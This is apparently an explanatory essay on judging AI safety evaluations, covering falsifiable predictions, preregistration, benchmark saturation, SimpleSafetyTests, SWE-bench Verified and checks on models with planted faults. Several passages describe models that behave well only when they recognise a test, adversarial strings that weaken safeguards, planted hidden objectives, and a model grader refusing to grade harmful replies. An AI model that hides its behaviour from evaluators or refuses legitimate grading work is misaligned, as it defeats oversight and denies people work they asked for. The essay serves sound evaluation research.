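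In a small sample, noise hides differences like these, so a test of a worthless theory usually finds no significant result. In a huge sample, the researcher finds a significant difference nearly every time, and even a worthless theory predicts its direction correctly about half the time. If a true theory would almost certainly succeed, success therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.

Now suppose a theory predicts a value within a range covering a twentieth of the plausible results. If a worthless theory's result is equally likely to fall anywhere among them, the ratio rises to 20. Meehl called the plausible range the *Spielraum*, a German word for room to move. *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, an account of his later work, explains that an error of 0.1 may mean something different in IQ points than in milligrams of arsenic, so nobody can judge how close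 a prediction came without knowing how far off it could have been.

Meehl (1990) added that a significant result on the same statistical test counts against a theory that predicts a value but in favour of one that predicts only a direction. The test measures departure from the predicted value in the first case and from zero in the second.

A developer who says "Our new model is safer than the last one" is predicting only a direction. Two versions of a model differ in so many ways that, over enough questions, one will nearly always refuse more often, so even a guess would be right about half the time. The developer's odds may be better than that. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critiques, mentions evidence that scores on safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. A more capable model might therefore score higher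 even if the developer's safety work had achieved nothing. A developer who understood that work well could make a riskier prediction, for example that it will cut usable replies to polite requests from 30 per cent to between 5 and 8 per cent, and change the answers to harmless questions by less than one percentage point.

Few people in AI can predict values that precisely, and Meehl did not insist on it. In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978), he preferred approximate values but recommended ranges, orderings and the shapes of curves where researchers had nothing better. An evaluator might predict the order in which a chatbot will refuse five kinds of request, from most often to least. There are 120 possible orders, so a correct forecast would be quite impressive. Several directional predictions also test a theory more severely than one does if they are independent, since a worthless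 theory would get five out of five right only one time in 32.

### What else the data could have shown

In a 2000 article, Roberts and Pashler argued that how well a good fit supports a theory depends on the data as well as the theory. They drew a square whose sides represented all the possible values of two measurements. They marked the area that the theory allowed and the area that the data covered, which depended on the data's variability. In all four of their drawings, the data fell where the theory allowed, but the fit was good evidence only when both areas were small.

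For the bank's chatbot, one side of the square could be the share of polite fraud requests it refuses, and the other the share of harmless questions it answers. The claim "The chatbot can tell fraud from ordinary banking" fits only results in the corner where both are near 100 per cent, while any result in the square would fit "The chatbot behaves responsibly."

Poor data can still fit a precise claim well. Suppose the evaluator sends only ten requests of each kind and the chatbot handles nine of each correctly. The 95 per cent confidence interval for each true rate runs from about 56 per cent to almost 100. The result looks close to the right corner, but a chatbot that helps with two polite fraud requests in five could also have produced it.

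The rival claims show which other results were likely. A chatbot that refuses only blunt requests would answer everything on the test, harmful or harmless, because all the test's harmful requests are polite. One that refuses everything would refuse the harmless requests too. If the evaluator can point to real systems that have produced those results, the prediction had a real chance of being wrong.

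### Arguments that no result can touch

Suppose a developer and a critic look at the same test of a chatbot. If the chatbot fails, the developer blames the setup, and if it passes, the developer accepts the result without checking. The critic takes a failure as proof of danger and a pass as proof that the chatbot is hiding something. Blaming the setup and suspecting a pass are both sometimes correct, since setups do go wrong and some models can recognise that they are being tested, but no result will change either person's mind.

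The critic makes an arithmetic mistake by expecting to be more worried whether the chatbot passes or fails. Suppose the critic thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the chatbot is dangerous, considers a pass and a failure equally likely, and would raise the estimate to 80 per cent after a failure. A pass must then lower it to 20 per cent, because the average of the two later estimates, weighted by the chance of each result, must equal the original 50 per cent. A critic who expects either result to raise the estimate should already have a higher one.

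The critic can consistently say that a pass is almost no evidence of safety if a dangerous chatbot would pass about as often as a safe one. The critic can even call a perfect score suspicious if deceptive systems get perfect scores more often than honest ones. But then the critic would have to count a few ordinary mistakes as reassuring, and few critics would be willing to do that.

The developer's habit can mislead even when every excuse is true. Suppose the chatbot really gave 12 usable replies, but the graders marked six of them as refusals and marked six refusals as usable. Their count is still 12, which is a failure. The developer rereads the 12 replies that the graders marked as usable, correctly strikes out six, and announces a pass with six. That total leaves out the other six usable replies, because nobody reread the 188 replies marked as refusals.

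To make the claim falsifiable, the developer would have to list beforehand the faults that would invalidate the test, and check for them whether the chatbot passes or fails. Regrading a random sample of all 200 replies would be enough to check the graders. If the developer thinks the requests are unrealistic, it should say so before the chatbot answers them, and predict how the chatbot would do on realistic ones.

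The critic would have to predict something that concealment would cause. A chatbot that behaves well only when it recognises a test should behave worse when nothing gives the test away. The critic might predict fewer than ten usable replies in an obvious test, and more than 20 when the evaluator hides the same requests in realistic conversations with customers. The critic would also have to agree that fewer than ten in both cases would lower the estimate of danger. If, as some critics will answer, a clever enough system could see through any test, then no evaluation could count for or against concealment, and the critic would have to argue from other evidence, such as how the developer trained the system.

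If neither side says in advance what would count as failure, the argument may never be settled. Meehl complained in 1978 that theories in the softer parts of psychology were seldom refuted. Instead, he said, researchers kept making excuses for bad results until people lost interest. One of his examples was the "risky shift", the idea that groups take bigger risks than individuals do. A reviewer who went through 196 papers from the 1960s concluded that the original problem was still unsolved after ten years of work.

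### When a later explanation is legitimate

If evaluators could never explain a failure afterwards, they would have to keep results they knew were wrong. In *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), Meehl allowed a theory to be rescued if it had already made precise and unexpected predictions that came true. The change that rescues it should affect a peripheral part of the theory, follow from its core and lead to new predictions. By this standard, evaluators can show some patience when a chatbot fails one prediction after meeting several narrow ones, but not if it had previously passed only easy tests.

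Mayo is more permissive about where an explanation comes from. In *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (Mayo, 2026), she recalls looking for what had dented her 1976 Camaro by searching for a car whose tail fin matched the dent exactly. She used the dent both to form her hypothesis and to test it. She thinks the test was good because a different type of fin could hardly have left the same dent. She makes the same point about the blurred eclipse plates from 1919, which the astronomers used both to work out what had gone wrong and to check their explanation.

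Another of her examples is searching a DNA database for a match with a criminal's sample. This works only if false matches are so rare that a search of the whole database is unlikely to produce one. At one false match per million comparisons, a search of a million innocent people would produce about one match by chance. Similarly, an evaluator who tries 40 explanations for a failed test may well find one that fits by accident.

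In AI, fresh data are usually easy to collect, so an evaluator can nearly always ask for a new prediction. Suppose the bank's chatbot gives 16 usable replies, and the logs show that the filter timed out in 12 of those cases. The developer says the evaluator sent the requests too fast. If so, 200 fresh requests at normal speed should produce about four usable replies, and the timeouts should return when the evaluator speeds up again. If the slower run produces 15, the explanation was wrong. If it produces four, the developer was right about the cause, but the bank still has a problem, because a fraudster can also send requests too fast.

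### The dispute over preregistration

Researchers *preregister* a study by depositing a dated plan of their hypotheses, methods and analyses before they see the data. The main philosophical defence of the practice is *The value of preregistration for psychological science*, by the psychologist Daniël Lakens. In a draft of the article, Lakens (2019) pointed out that researchers who only wanted to avoid fooling themselves could make a mental note of their plans. They write the plan down so that other people can judge how severely the study tested its claim. The plan should therefore state both the analysis the researchers will run and the results that would show their prediction was wrong. Otherwise, like the Texas sharpshooter who shoots at a barn and then paints the target around the holes, they could decide what counts as success after seeing the results.

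A reader may learn from a study's plan that the study could never have failed, and Lakens did not claim that having a plan makes a study better. He imagined a reviewer who reads about a curved relationship that the researchers had not predicted. The reviewer finds the result convincing because their own unpublished data show the same curve. The reviewer sensibly changes their mind after learning from the plan and the raw data that the researchers stopped early and could have calculated their outcome in eight ways, only one of which gave a significant curve.

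In *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, Rubin (2025) argues that preregistered plans don't help in two kinds of case. The first is when readers use Popper's measure of severity. Suppose a researcher runs three tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and reports only the one that worked. The chance of at least one false alarm was 1 − 0.95³, or 14 per cent, so on Mayo's account the severity is 86 per cent at worst, not the 95 per cent that the report implies. The unreported tests don't affect Popper's measure, which depends only on the published hypothesis, the published result and background knowledge. Other scientists can use these to judge whether the result was surprising and whether the test included a serious rival, so they don't need to see a plan.

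Rubin is right about Popper's measure, but that measure doesn't distinguish test A from test B, so this argument gives evaluators little reason to do without plans. The argument also relies on rival scientists to criticise the work and repeat the test. Outsiders often can't repeat a test that a developer ran on an unreleased model, and they have no other way to find out about nine earlier attempts that failed.

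The second case is more troublesome. Supporters of preregistration often describe it as "a plan, not a prison", and let researchers depart from it for good reasons. A researcher might plan one statistical test, discover that the two groups vary by different amounts, and switch to a test that allows for this. But Mayo's severity depends on how the procedure would behave if repeated many times. Other samples would have prompted other switches, and nobody knows how many. Rubin concludes that nobody can calculate the error rate, so the reader is no better off than without a plan. In five fields that Rubin reviews, an average of about three-quarters of preregistered studies departed from their plans at least once.

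Lakens later proposed in *When and how to deviate from a preregistration* (2024) that researchers judge each departure by how it affects the test's severity and the validity of the conclusion. Rubin objects that this still leaves out the departures researchers would have made if their sample had been different. Mayo agrees with Lakens about the purpose of preregistration but thinks an unplanned test can also be severe.

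Rubin shows that a plan with open-ended exceptions cannot give an exact error rate, but someone who has the plan can still see that the analysis changed and ask what result the original analysis would have given. If both analyses give the same result, the change did not cause it. The researchers can also name their exceptions beforehand. With one planned test and one named fallback, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 10 per cent.

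Rubin accepts that fixed plans can work in factory quality control, where inspectors know their process well. AI evaluation is similar in some ways, because the evaluator can run the same requests through the same version of a model many times and can write the scoring rules as code before the first run. But the model may be new, and it may do things that nobody planned for.

### Thresholds fixed before a model is trained

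Suppose a developer commits, before training a model, to delay release if the model exceeds a certain score on a dangerous-capability test. Committing early prevents one kind of cheating, in which the developer sees the score and then sets the threshold above it. After a score of 62 per cent it could choose 70, and after a score of 72 it could choose 80, so no score could count as a failure.

A threshold set in advance may still be useless. If the bank and the developer had agreed in January that the chatbot would fail only if it gave at least 100 usable replies out of 200, almost any chatbot would have passed in March. The threshold has to lie between what the claim predicts and what the rival predicts, as ten lies between four and 20.

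Rubin's second case is a difficulty here because months may pass between the commitment and the test. The new model might write its answers in a form that the scoring program misreads. Keeping to the plan would then produce a wrong score, but if the evaluator changes the program, the developer may press for changes that help its model pass. The plan should therefore list foreseeable repairs, and the evaluator should make them whatever the first score was. If an unforeseen problem arises, someone outside the developer's team could choose the repair before learning how it would change the score. The developer should then publish the scores from both versions of the program. Moving the threshold is more serious than repairing the program, because it changes the claim. A developer that moves the threshold should report that the model crossed the old one.

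Some scientific journals use a stricter arrangement called the *registered report*. Reviewers examine the proposal before the researchers collect any data, and the journal commits to publishing the results. An outside evaluator could make the same agreement with a developer.

The developer can also predict the score. If it predicts, based on earlier models, that the new one will score between 35 and 45 per cent, and the new one scores 12, the evaluator should look for a broken tool or a bad prompt, even though 12 is well below the threshold. With only a threshold, the developer could accept the 12 as good news.

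### From a score to a claim

A prediction can come true and still support less than people want to conclude from it. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, borrow a method from educational testing, where researchers have long asked what an exam mark shows about a student. A conclusion follows from a score only together with certain assumptions. The evaluator should state the conclusion, list what it assumes, gather evidence for and against each assumption, and then cut the conclusion back to what the evidence supports. Applied to the bank's chatbot, four of their steps look like this:

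| Step | Conclusion | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The chatbot would do as well on other requests of the same kind | The developer did not train on the 200 requests, and they are a large enough random sample of their kind |
| Extrapolation | It would do as well on other tests of fraud | The result survives changes of wording, topic and scoring method |
| Conceptualisation | It refuses to help with fraud | The requests cover the main kinds of fraud, and "usable reply" captures what matters |
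| Decision | The bank should release it | The benefits justify the remaining harm, the decision is fair to different groups of customers, and it has no bad wider effects |

Freiesleben and Zezulka compare the steps of the argument to the spans of a bridge, because the whole argument may fail if one of them does. Their example is ImageNet, a famous test of recognising objects in photographs. When researchers collected new photographs by the same method, models scored about 11 to 14 per cent worse, but the order of the models stayed the same. ImageNet was therefore a better guide to which model was best than to how often a model would be right. Safety thresholds depend on the actual rate, so a claim that a model helps with fewer than 10 per cent of requests might not hold on a new test, even if the model is still safer than its competitor.

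Their other case is a test that every system did badly on. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American 15-year-olds, including school grades and hardship at home. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best models scored 0.23 for hardship and 0.19 for grades. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept only that predictions from the data usually available will probably be poor, not that such outcomes are inherently unpredictable. The data covered only 4,242 families, with nearly 13,000 facts about each, and later interviews with 40 of the families turned up influences that the survey had missed, such as one girl's strong network of support outside her immediate family. When every system scores badly, the test may be as much the reason as the systems are, and the same applies when every system scores well.

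Safety benchmarks often leave such assumptions unstated. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that only 34 per cent were explicit about which risks they covered. For 79 per cent, the main or only measure was the proportion of outcomes in one of two categories, such as harmful or harmless. They warn that halving a toxicity score may not halve the harm, and that two systems with similar scores can differ tenfold in the risk they pose, depending on how often people make dangerous requests.

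The bank's chatbot shows why the last step in the table is so demanding. Suppose its true rate is 2 per cent. If customers send it 50 polite requests for help with fraud each month, it will give about one usable reply. If the developer puts the same chatbot on a public website that receives 50,000, it will give about 1,000. A bank might reasonably accept one usable reply a month, but the same test result would be a poor reason to accept 1,000.

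## Finding out why nearly every system passes

Evaluators often take over a test that other people designed and find that almost every system already passes it. They can't tell from the pass rate whether the systems are good or the test is poor. To find out, they have to measure how closely the scores cluster and then look for the cause.

### How to measure saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, proposed a *saturation index* that runs from 0 to 1. It compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best system with the gap that chance could produce. Chance matters because a test has a limited number of questions, so another set of the same kind would have given slightly different scores. The standard error measures the typical size of such differences. If $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the two scores, written as fractions, the calculation is

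$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}} \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE} \qquad \text{index} = e^{-R^2}$$

Here $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the "effective" number of questions, which Akhtar and colleagues set to the square root of the actual number. The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the standard error. They call an index of 0.7 or more high, and 0.9 or more very high.

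On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, for example, the best system in their data scored 99.2 per cent and the fifth-best 98.2, a difference of five problems. The square root of 500 is 22.4, so the standard error is √((0.0079 + 0.0177)/22.4), or 0.034. *R* is 0.01/0.034, or 0.30, and the index is 0.92, which counts as very high saturation by this measure.

Most of that result comes from the square root. If the formula uses all 500 problems, the standard error falls to 0.007, *R* rises to 1.4 and the index drops to 0.14, which counts as low. The same change lowers the category of every other benchmark that Akhtar and colleagues worked through in detail, though LiveBench drops only from very high to high.

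| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth, in points | Index with the square root | Index with all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (regularly updated questions) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

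Akhtar and colleagues shrank the question counts because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. They argue that with the full counts, the largest tests would have tiny standard errors and an artificially low index. But the low index would not be artificial, because a test with 100,000 questions can detect differences that a test with 100 would miss.

A better defence is that the usual formula leaves out some of the uncertainty. Leaderboards use different prompts and scoring rules, and some questions are near copies of each other. An evaluator could measure the effect of prompts and scoring rules by running the same system several times with different ones, but there is no reason to expect the result to match a square root. The formula also treats the two scores as independent, although both systems answered the same questions. Counting the questions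 that one system got right and the other got wrong would give a more accurate comparison.

Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their choices affected the index. When they used the full number of questions, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 18.3 per cent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. When they compared the first system with the third instead of the fifth, 48.3 per cent stayed in the same category. The index is therefore reasonable for ranking benchmarks by saturation but poor for deciding whether a particular benchmark is saturated.

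For a single benchmark, *R* is easier to interpret than the index. Statisticians usually want a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors before they call two scores different, and an *R* of 1.96 gives an index of only 0.02. Math-500 has an *R* below 1.96 even with all 500 problems, so the "low" category can include tests that don't separate the best systems.

The index also doesn't measure whether scores are near the highest possible score, which is half of what saturation means, because Akhtar and colleagues treat the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, although its best systems score only about 79 per cent. Akhtar and colleagues call this *stagnation* and note that better systems might later spread the scores out again.

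*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applied the index to different kinds of task. The mathematics benchmarks with a high index all had near-perfect top scores. All but one of the writing benchmarks also had a high index, but most of the writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum. Majumdar suggests that a writing prompt leaves out what a particular reader would like, so no system can satisfy every reader. Disagreement among graders could produce the same pattern. Whichever explanation is right, evaluators who report the index should also report the top score.

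### What the saturated benchmarks had in common

Of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9. A benchmark's age and its number of questions were the most consistent predictors of a high index.

About 43 per cent of the benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55 per cent of those more than five years old, but this modest trend was not statistically significant on its own. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that developers gradually tune their systems to any test that stays the same, though they acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause. Popularity seemed to matter less than age, since citation counts were not significantly associated with saturation once they allowed for age.

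The effect of size comes partly from the formula. More questions mean a smaller standard error, so if two tests have the same gap, the larger one will have a lower index. A larger test is still better at separating systems, but the finding doesn't show that its questions stay difficult for longer.

Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. Multiple-choice tests were about as saturated as tests with open-ended answers. The 40 benchmarks with documented faults, such as wrong answer keys, were more often saturated than the other 20, but they were also older.

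The most surprising claim is that keeping the questions private doesn't prevent saturation. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to support it. Four benchmarks picked at random from the 60 would all be unsaturated about 6 per cent of the time. So even if none of the private benchmarks had been saturated, a test based on a simple count would have narrowly missed the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance. The comparison could hardly have detected a benefit of secrecy, however large, so failing to find one is only weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help.

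### Six explanations for a high pass rate

None of these measurements shows whether a pass can be trusted. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can be good news, because systems that have mastered a task should all do well on it. The evaluator has to compare mastery with at least five other explanations for saturation.

| Explanation | How to check | What a pass is worth if the explanation is right |
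|---|---|---|
| The systems have mastered the task | Write new items of the same kind and difficulty; scores should hold up under careful grading | It is credible |
| The pool contains only similar systems | Run older systems, or systems without the relevant training; they should do much worse | It is credible, because a bad system would have failed |
| The items are too easy | Test the same ability with subtler or harder items; scores should fall and spread out | It rules out only gross faults |
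| Developers trained on the items or close variants | Compare the old items with fresh ones of equal difficulty; scores should fall on the fresh ones | It shows little about items the system has not seen |
| The grader is lenient | Regrade a random sample of passing answers, and give the grader answers known to be bad | It shows little until someone has regraded the answers |
| The models recognise the test and behave differently | Run the same items with and without signs of a test; behaviour should change | It describes behaviour in tests only |

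Nearly every system may pass for several reasons at once. The best score on Math-500 was 6.9 per cent when the benchmark appeared in 2021, so systems have plainly become better at mathematics. But Akhtar and colleagues list contamination (test material getting into training data) as a known problem with Math-500. Testing systems on new problems would show how much of the 99.2 per cent score depends on contamination.

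Mastery is the hardest explanation to confirm, because a lenient grader can give the same perfect score to a system that hasn't mastered the task. Evaluators can only make mastery more plausible by checking the other explanations. Running the test on a system with a planted fault is a particularly direct check, because the evaluator knows the system should fail.

### The case of SimpleSafetyTests

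Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) wrote *SimpleSafetyTests*, a set of 100 short requests that almost any chatbot should refuse, with 20 in each of five areas, including child abuse, fraud and suicide. One is a request for bomb-making instructions. They sent the requests to 15 language models, and three trained people graded every reply.

In 2023 the test separated systems well. Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 gave no unsafe replies, and GPT-4 gave one. But eight of the 15 models gave more than 20, and the worst, Dolly v2, gave 69.

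Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* page covers 81 systems and marks the test as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the top systems. The page's results come from HELM Safety, a set of five safety benchmarks that Stanford researchers run on many systems. Future of Life Institute (2025) published HELM Safety scores for six prominent models, on a scale where 1 is the safest. These include scores on HarmBench, another benchmark of harmful requests.

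| Model | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Grok-4 | 0.92 | 0.40 |

**Similar systems.** Pass rates on SimpleSafetyTests have risen since 2023 partly because different systems are being tested. Many of the open models that Vidgen and colleagues tested had no safeguards. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) began with 24 models from nine developers, chosen for their results on popular capability tests. Prominent developers now usually train their models to refuse blunt requests, so we would expect such a group to pass. The failures in 2023 show that SimpleSafetyTests can detect a system without that training, so a pass today is still fair evidence that a model has some working safeguards.

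**Easy items.** The HarmBench column shows how little else a pass on SimpleSafetyTests establishes. If a customer counts 0.95 or more on SimpleSafetyTests as a pass and regards any model below 0.7 on HarmBench as faulty, both good models pass, but so do three of the four faulty ones. That gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.33. Six models are too few for a precise figure, but DeepSeek R1 scored 0.98 on SimpleSafetyTests and 0.47 on HarmBench, so a high score on blunt requests doesn't guarantee a high score on other harmful ones.

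Some systems scored low on HarmBench even though HELM Safety sends the requests directly. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page notes this difference from the original benchmark, which disguises the requests with 16 attack methods. The same page marks HarmBench as saturated too, although scores range from 0.40 to 0.98. A test can stop separating the best systems while still separating the others, so an evaluator should look at the whole list of scores before retiring a test labelled saturated.

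Disguising the requests reveals further differences between models. Kaiyom and colleagues added strings of apparent gibberish that a program had found to weaken models' safeguards, and HarmBench scores fell by an average of 25.9 per cent. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 0.91 to 0.63, while GPT-4o mini fell from 0.85 to 0.77. A customer who expected attacks but relied on the plain-request scores would therefore have chosen the wrong model.

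Tests with longer conversations can also leave room for failure. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for a new model, Beam, averaged over several turns of conversation. Beam refused or steered away from 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and complied with 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. Reflection presents the 88.9 per cent as the best result among comparable open-weight models, which anyone can download. Even so, about one harmful request in nine got through, so the score was well below the maximum.

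**Training on the items.** Vidgen and colleagues put all 100 requests online under an open licence, so any developer could have trained on them. The effect of this is harder to judge on a safety test than on a mathematics test, because developers are supposed to teach a chatbot to refuse requests for bombs, and a refusal learned from a published example is still a refusal. The pass is misleading only if the chatbot has learned to refuse just those particular sentences.

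To check whether earlier exposure to the test requests raised a model's score, an evaluator could ask other people to write 100 new requests to the same specification. If the model refuses 99 of the old requests and 97 of the new ones, exposure has probably made little difference. If it refuses only 80 of the new ones, the old score was misleading. The evaluator could also delete part of a published item and ask the model to fill the gap. Akhtar and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 and Claude filled such gaps in real test questions with suspicious accuracy.

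Rewording the test items won't help if the developer has trained the model for every kind of harm on the test and the real danger lies elsewhere. Yu and colleagues found that 81 per cent of the safety benchmarks they reviewed test only for known risks that the designers defined beforehand. A developer can legitimately prepare a model for such a test and still leave faults that none of the items would reveal.

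**Lenient grading.** The three human graders for SimpleSafetyTests all agreed on 92 per cent of the replies. Vidgen and colleagues also tried five automatic graders on the same replies. The widely used Perspective API matched the human verdict on 72 per cent of them, and the best grader, a prompt to GPT-4, on 89 per cent. The figures for automatic graders combine two kinds of error that have opposite effects on a model's score. If a grader flags safe replies, the score falls and someone will probably notice. Missing unsafe replies raises the score, and a program that marked every reply as safe would give every model a perfect one.

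Kaiyom and colleagues found a subtler problem when they considered using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a grader. It often refused to grade harmful material. It graded only 72.8 per cent of one set of replies from a weak model, so they chose other graders. Suppose a model gives 40 harmful replies out of 100, and the grader refuses to grade 27 of the harmful ones. If the evaluator drops those 27, 13 harmful replies remain out of 73, and the apparent rate of harm falls from 40 per cent to 18. An evaluator should therefore check how many grades are missing and for which replies.

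The published results for SimpleSafetyTests thus support the narrow claim that most prominent models refuse crude requests for help with serious harm. Vidgen and colleagues themselves say that a perfect score shows only that the test has found no risks. Kaiyom and colleagues included the test as a lower bound, and in 2024 they already saw signs of saturation in the best models' high scores.

### When a model recognises a test

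Many current models write out their reasoning before answering. An evaluator can search that reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test" and report how many runs contain one. This rate of *voiced* test awareness is easy to misread, because it misses runs where the model recognises a test but doesn't mention it, and mentioning a test may not change how the model behaves.

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 1,000 times, and it mentions a test in 200 of the runs. It behaves badly in two of those 200 (1 per cent) and in 40 of the other 800 (5 per cent). This difference could arise even if recognising a test doesn't make the model behave better, because the scenarios that look most artificial may also be the ones where the right choice is most obvious.

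A change in the rate is just as hard to interpret. If further training cuts it from 20 per cent to 2, the model may have become worse at spotting tests, or it may have stopped mentioning them. The second would be worse for the evaluator than the original 20 per cent, because the model would still recognise the tests but no longer say so.

The evaluator can get better evidence from an experiment that, as with the bank's chatbot, compares an obvious test with the same requests hidden in realistic conversations. The evaluator should first check that the model doesn't recognise the realistic version as a test, for example by asking it in separate runs to guess which conversations are tests. Otherwise, if the model gives harmful help equally often in both versions, that might only mean it recognised both as tests.

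Recognizing a test could also make a model behave worse. A model might comply with a request for malware if it took the request to be a harmless exercise, but refuse the same request from a real user. So evaluators can't assume that correcting for test awareness would always lower a safety score.

Recognising the test is probably a less serious problem for SimpleSafetyTests than for more elaborate evaluations. Its requests look like test items, and Vidgen and colleagues concede that real users may rarely write that way, but a model with reasonable safeguards would refuse to explain how to make a bomb whether or not it suspected a test. Recognition matters more when the evaluator wants to know what a model would do if it thought nobody was watching, such as whether an AI agent with access to a company's email would misuse it. Such a test is meant to catch models that behave well only when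 observed, and those models could pass by recognising it.

### When correct answers fail

Faulty items can also make a failure uninformative, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems that OpenAI released in 2024. A system receives a description of a bug or a missing feature and writes a change to the code, which automatic tests then accept or reject. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends that developers switch to a different benchmark.

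Over six months, the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining problems were too hard for the models or were faulty. It examined the 138 problems that models often failed, about 27.6 per cent of the set. At least 59.4 per cent of those, about 82, had tests that rejected working solutions. According to Akhtar and colleagues' summary of the audit, some tests were too narrow and others too wide. A narrow test might accept only one way of writing the solution, and a wide one might check for features missing from the problem description.

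Suppose a capable system fails a sound problem 5 per cent of the time and an incapable one fails it 99 per cent of the time. The incapable system is then about 20 times as likely to fail, so a failure is evidence that a system is incapable. If the tests are so narrow that even the capable system fails 90 per cent of the time, the ratio falls to 1.1, and a failure is almost as uninformative as a pass on a test that every system passes.

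These faults also lower the highest possible score. If 82 of the 500 problems rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6 per cent, less than three points above the best score at the time. The real maximum is less clear, because a faulty test may accept some correct solutions, and the other 362 problems may have faults too. Still, much of the gap between the models' scores and 100 per cent was due to the tests, so a reader who assumed that 100 per cent was possible would have overestimated how far the models were from perfect performance.

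Contamination makes such scores even harder to interpret. OpenAI also reported that the benchmark's problems had increasingly appeared in training data. When a test requires a detail that the problem doesn't state, a model that has memorised the original solution can pass, while a model that is better at programming but has never seen the solution fails. Passing such a test may therefore reflect memory, and failing it may reveal little about programming ability. A score well above 83.6 per cent would be a reason to look for memorised solutions.

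OpenAI had competed on this benchmark, and a developer that blames the scoring once progress slows deserves some suspicion. But OpenAI's complaint about contamination cast doubt on high scores, including its own, and other programmers can check whether a test rejects working code. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently, also labels it flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

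However, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, its audit was suited to finding tests that reject correct solutions but not tests that accept wrong ones. Problems with overly lenient tests would mostly be among the 362 that models usually passed. The developer of the bank's chatbot made a similar mistake by rereading only the replies that counted against it. To learn how far a score is off in either direction, an auditor should randomly sample both the passes and the failures.

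## Checking the test on systems with a known fault

The most direct way to find out whether a test can detect a fault is to run it on a system that has one. To check a smoke alarm's test button, for example, you would press it on an alarm with a dead sensor. AI researchers can train a flaw into a model on purpose (a *planted fault*) and see whether the test detects it.

### How to run the check

The evaluator should first choose the fault that the test most needs to rule out. For the bank's chatbot, that fault was helping with fraud when asked politely. The evaluator needs a separate check for each serious fault.

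Someone then makes one set of systems with the fault and another without it. Both sets should start from the same model and get the same training, except for the examples that teach the fault. Otherwise the test may react to a side effect of the training rather than the fault. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) had this problem with its collection of 56 models with planted faults. A mistake in the training data made some models add an invented user reply to the end of their answers. This happened in 20.3 per cent of the sampled transcripts, almost all from models trained by one method. An investigator could have used the invented replies to recognise those models without finding the planted fault, so the researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments.

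The people who make the systems also have to confirm that the fault is there, by some means other than the test they are checking. If the training didn't produce the fault, the system should pass, and the evaluator would wrongly count that pass as a miss.

Whoever runs the test should not know which systems have the fault, because that knowledge could affect how they judge a borderline answer. In an early exercise of this kind at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, one team trained a model with a hidden objective, and four other teams, separated from the first by an information barrier, investigated it. Three of the four found the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

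The test has to stay the same, including its prompts, graders, time limit and pass mark. If the evaluator adds questions after hearing about the fault, the check measures a different test. The check estimates the test's *sensitivity*, the share of faulty systems it catches, and its false-alarm rate, the share of sound systems it wrongly fails. The evaluator should report a confidence interval for each.

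### From 12 catches in 20 to a likelihood ratio

Suppose the evaluator makes 20 chatbots that give way to polite requests and 20 that don't. The test fails 12 of the faulty chatbots and one of the sound ones, so its sensitivity is 60 per cent and its false-alarm rate is 5 per cent. A sound chatbot is therefore about 2.4 times as likely to pass as a faulty one (a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.40). If the bank thought there was a 10 per cent chance that its own chatbot had the fault, a pass should lower that to 4.5 per cent. A faulty chatbot is 12 times as likely to fail as a sound one (0.60/0.05), so a failure should raise the bank's estimate from 10 to 57 per cent.

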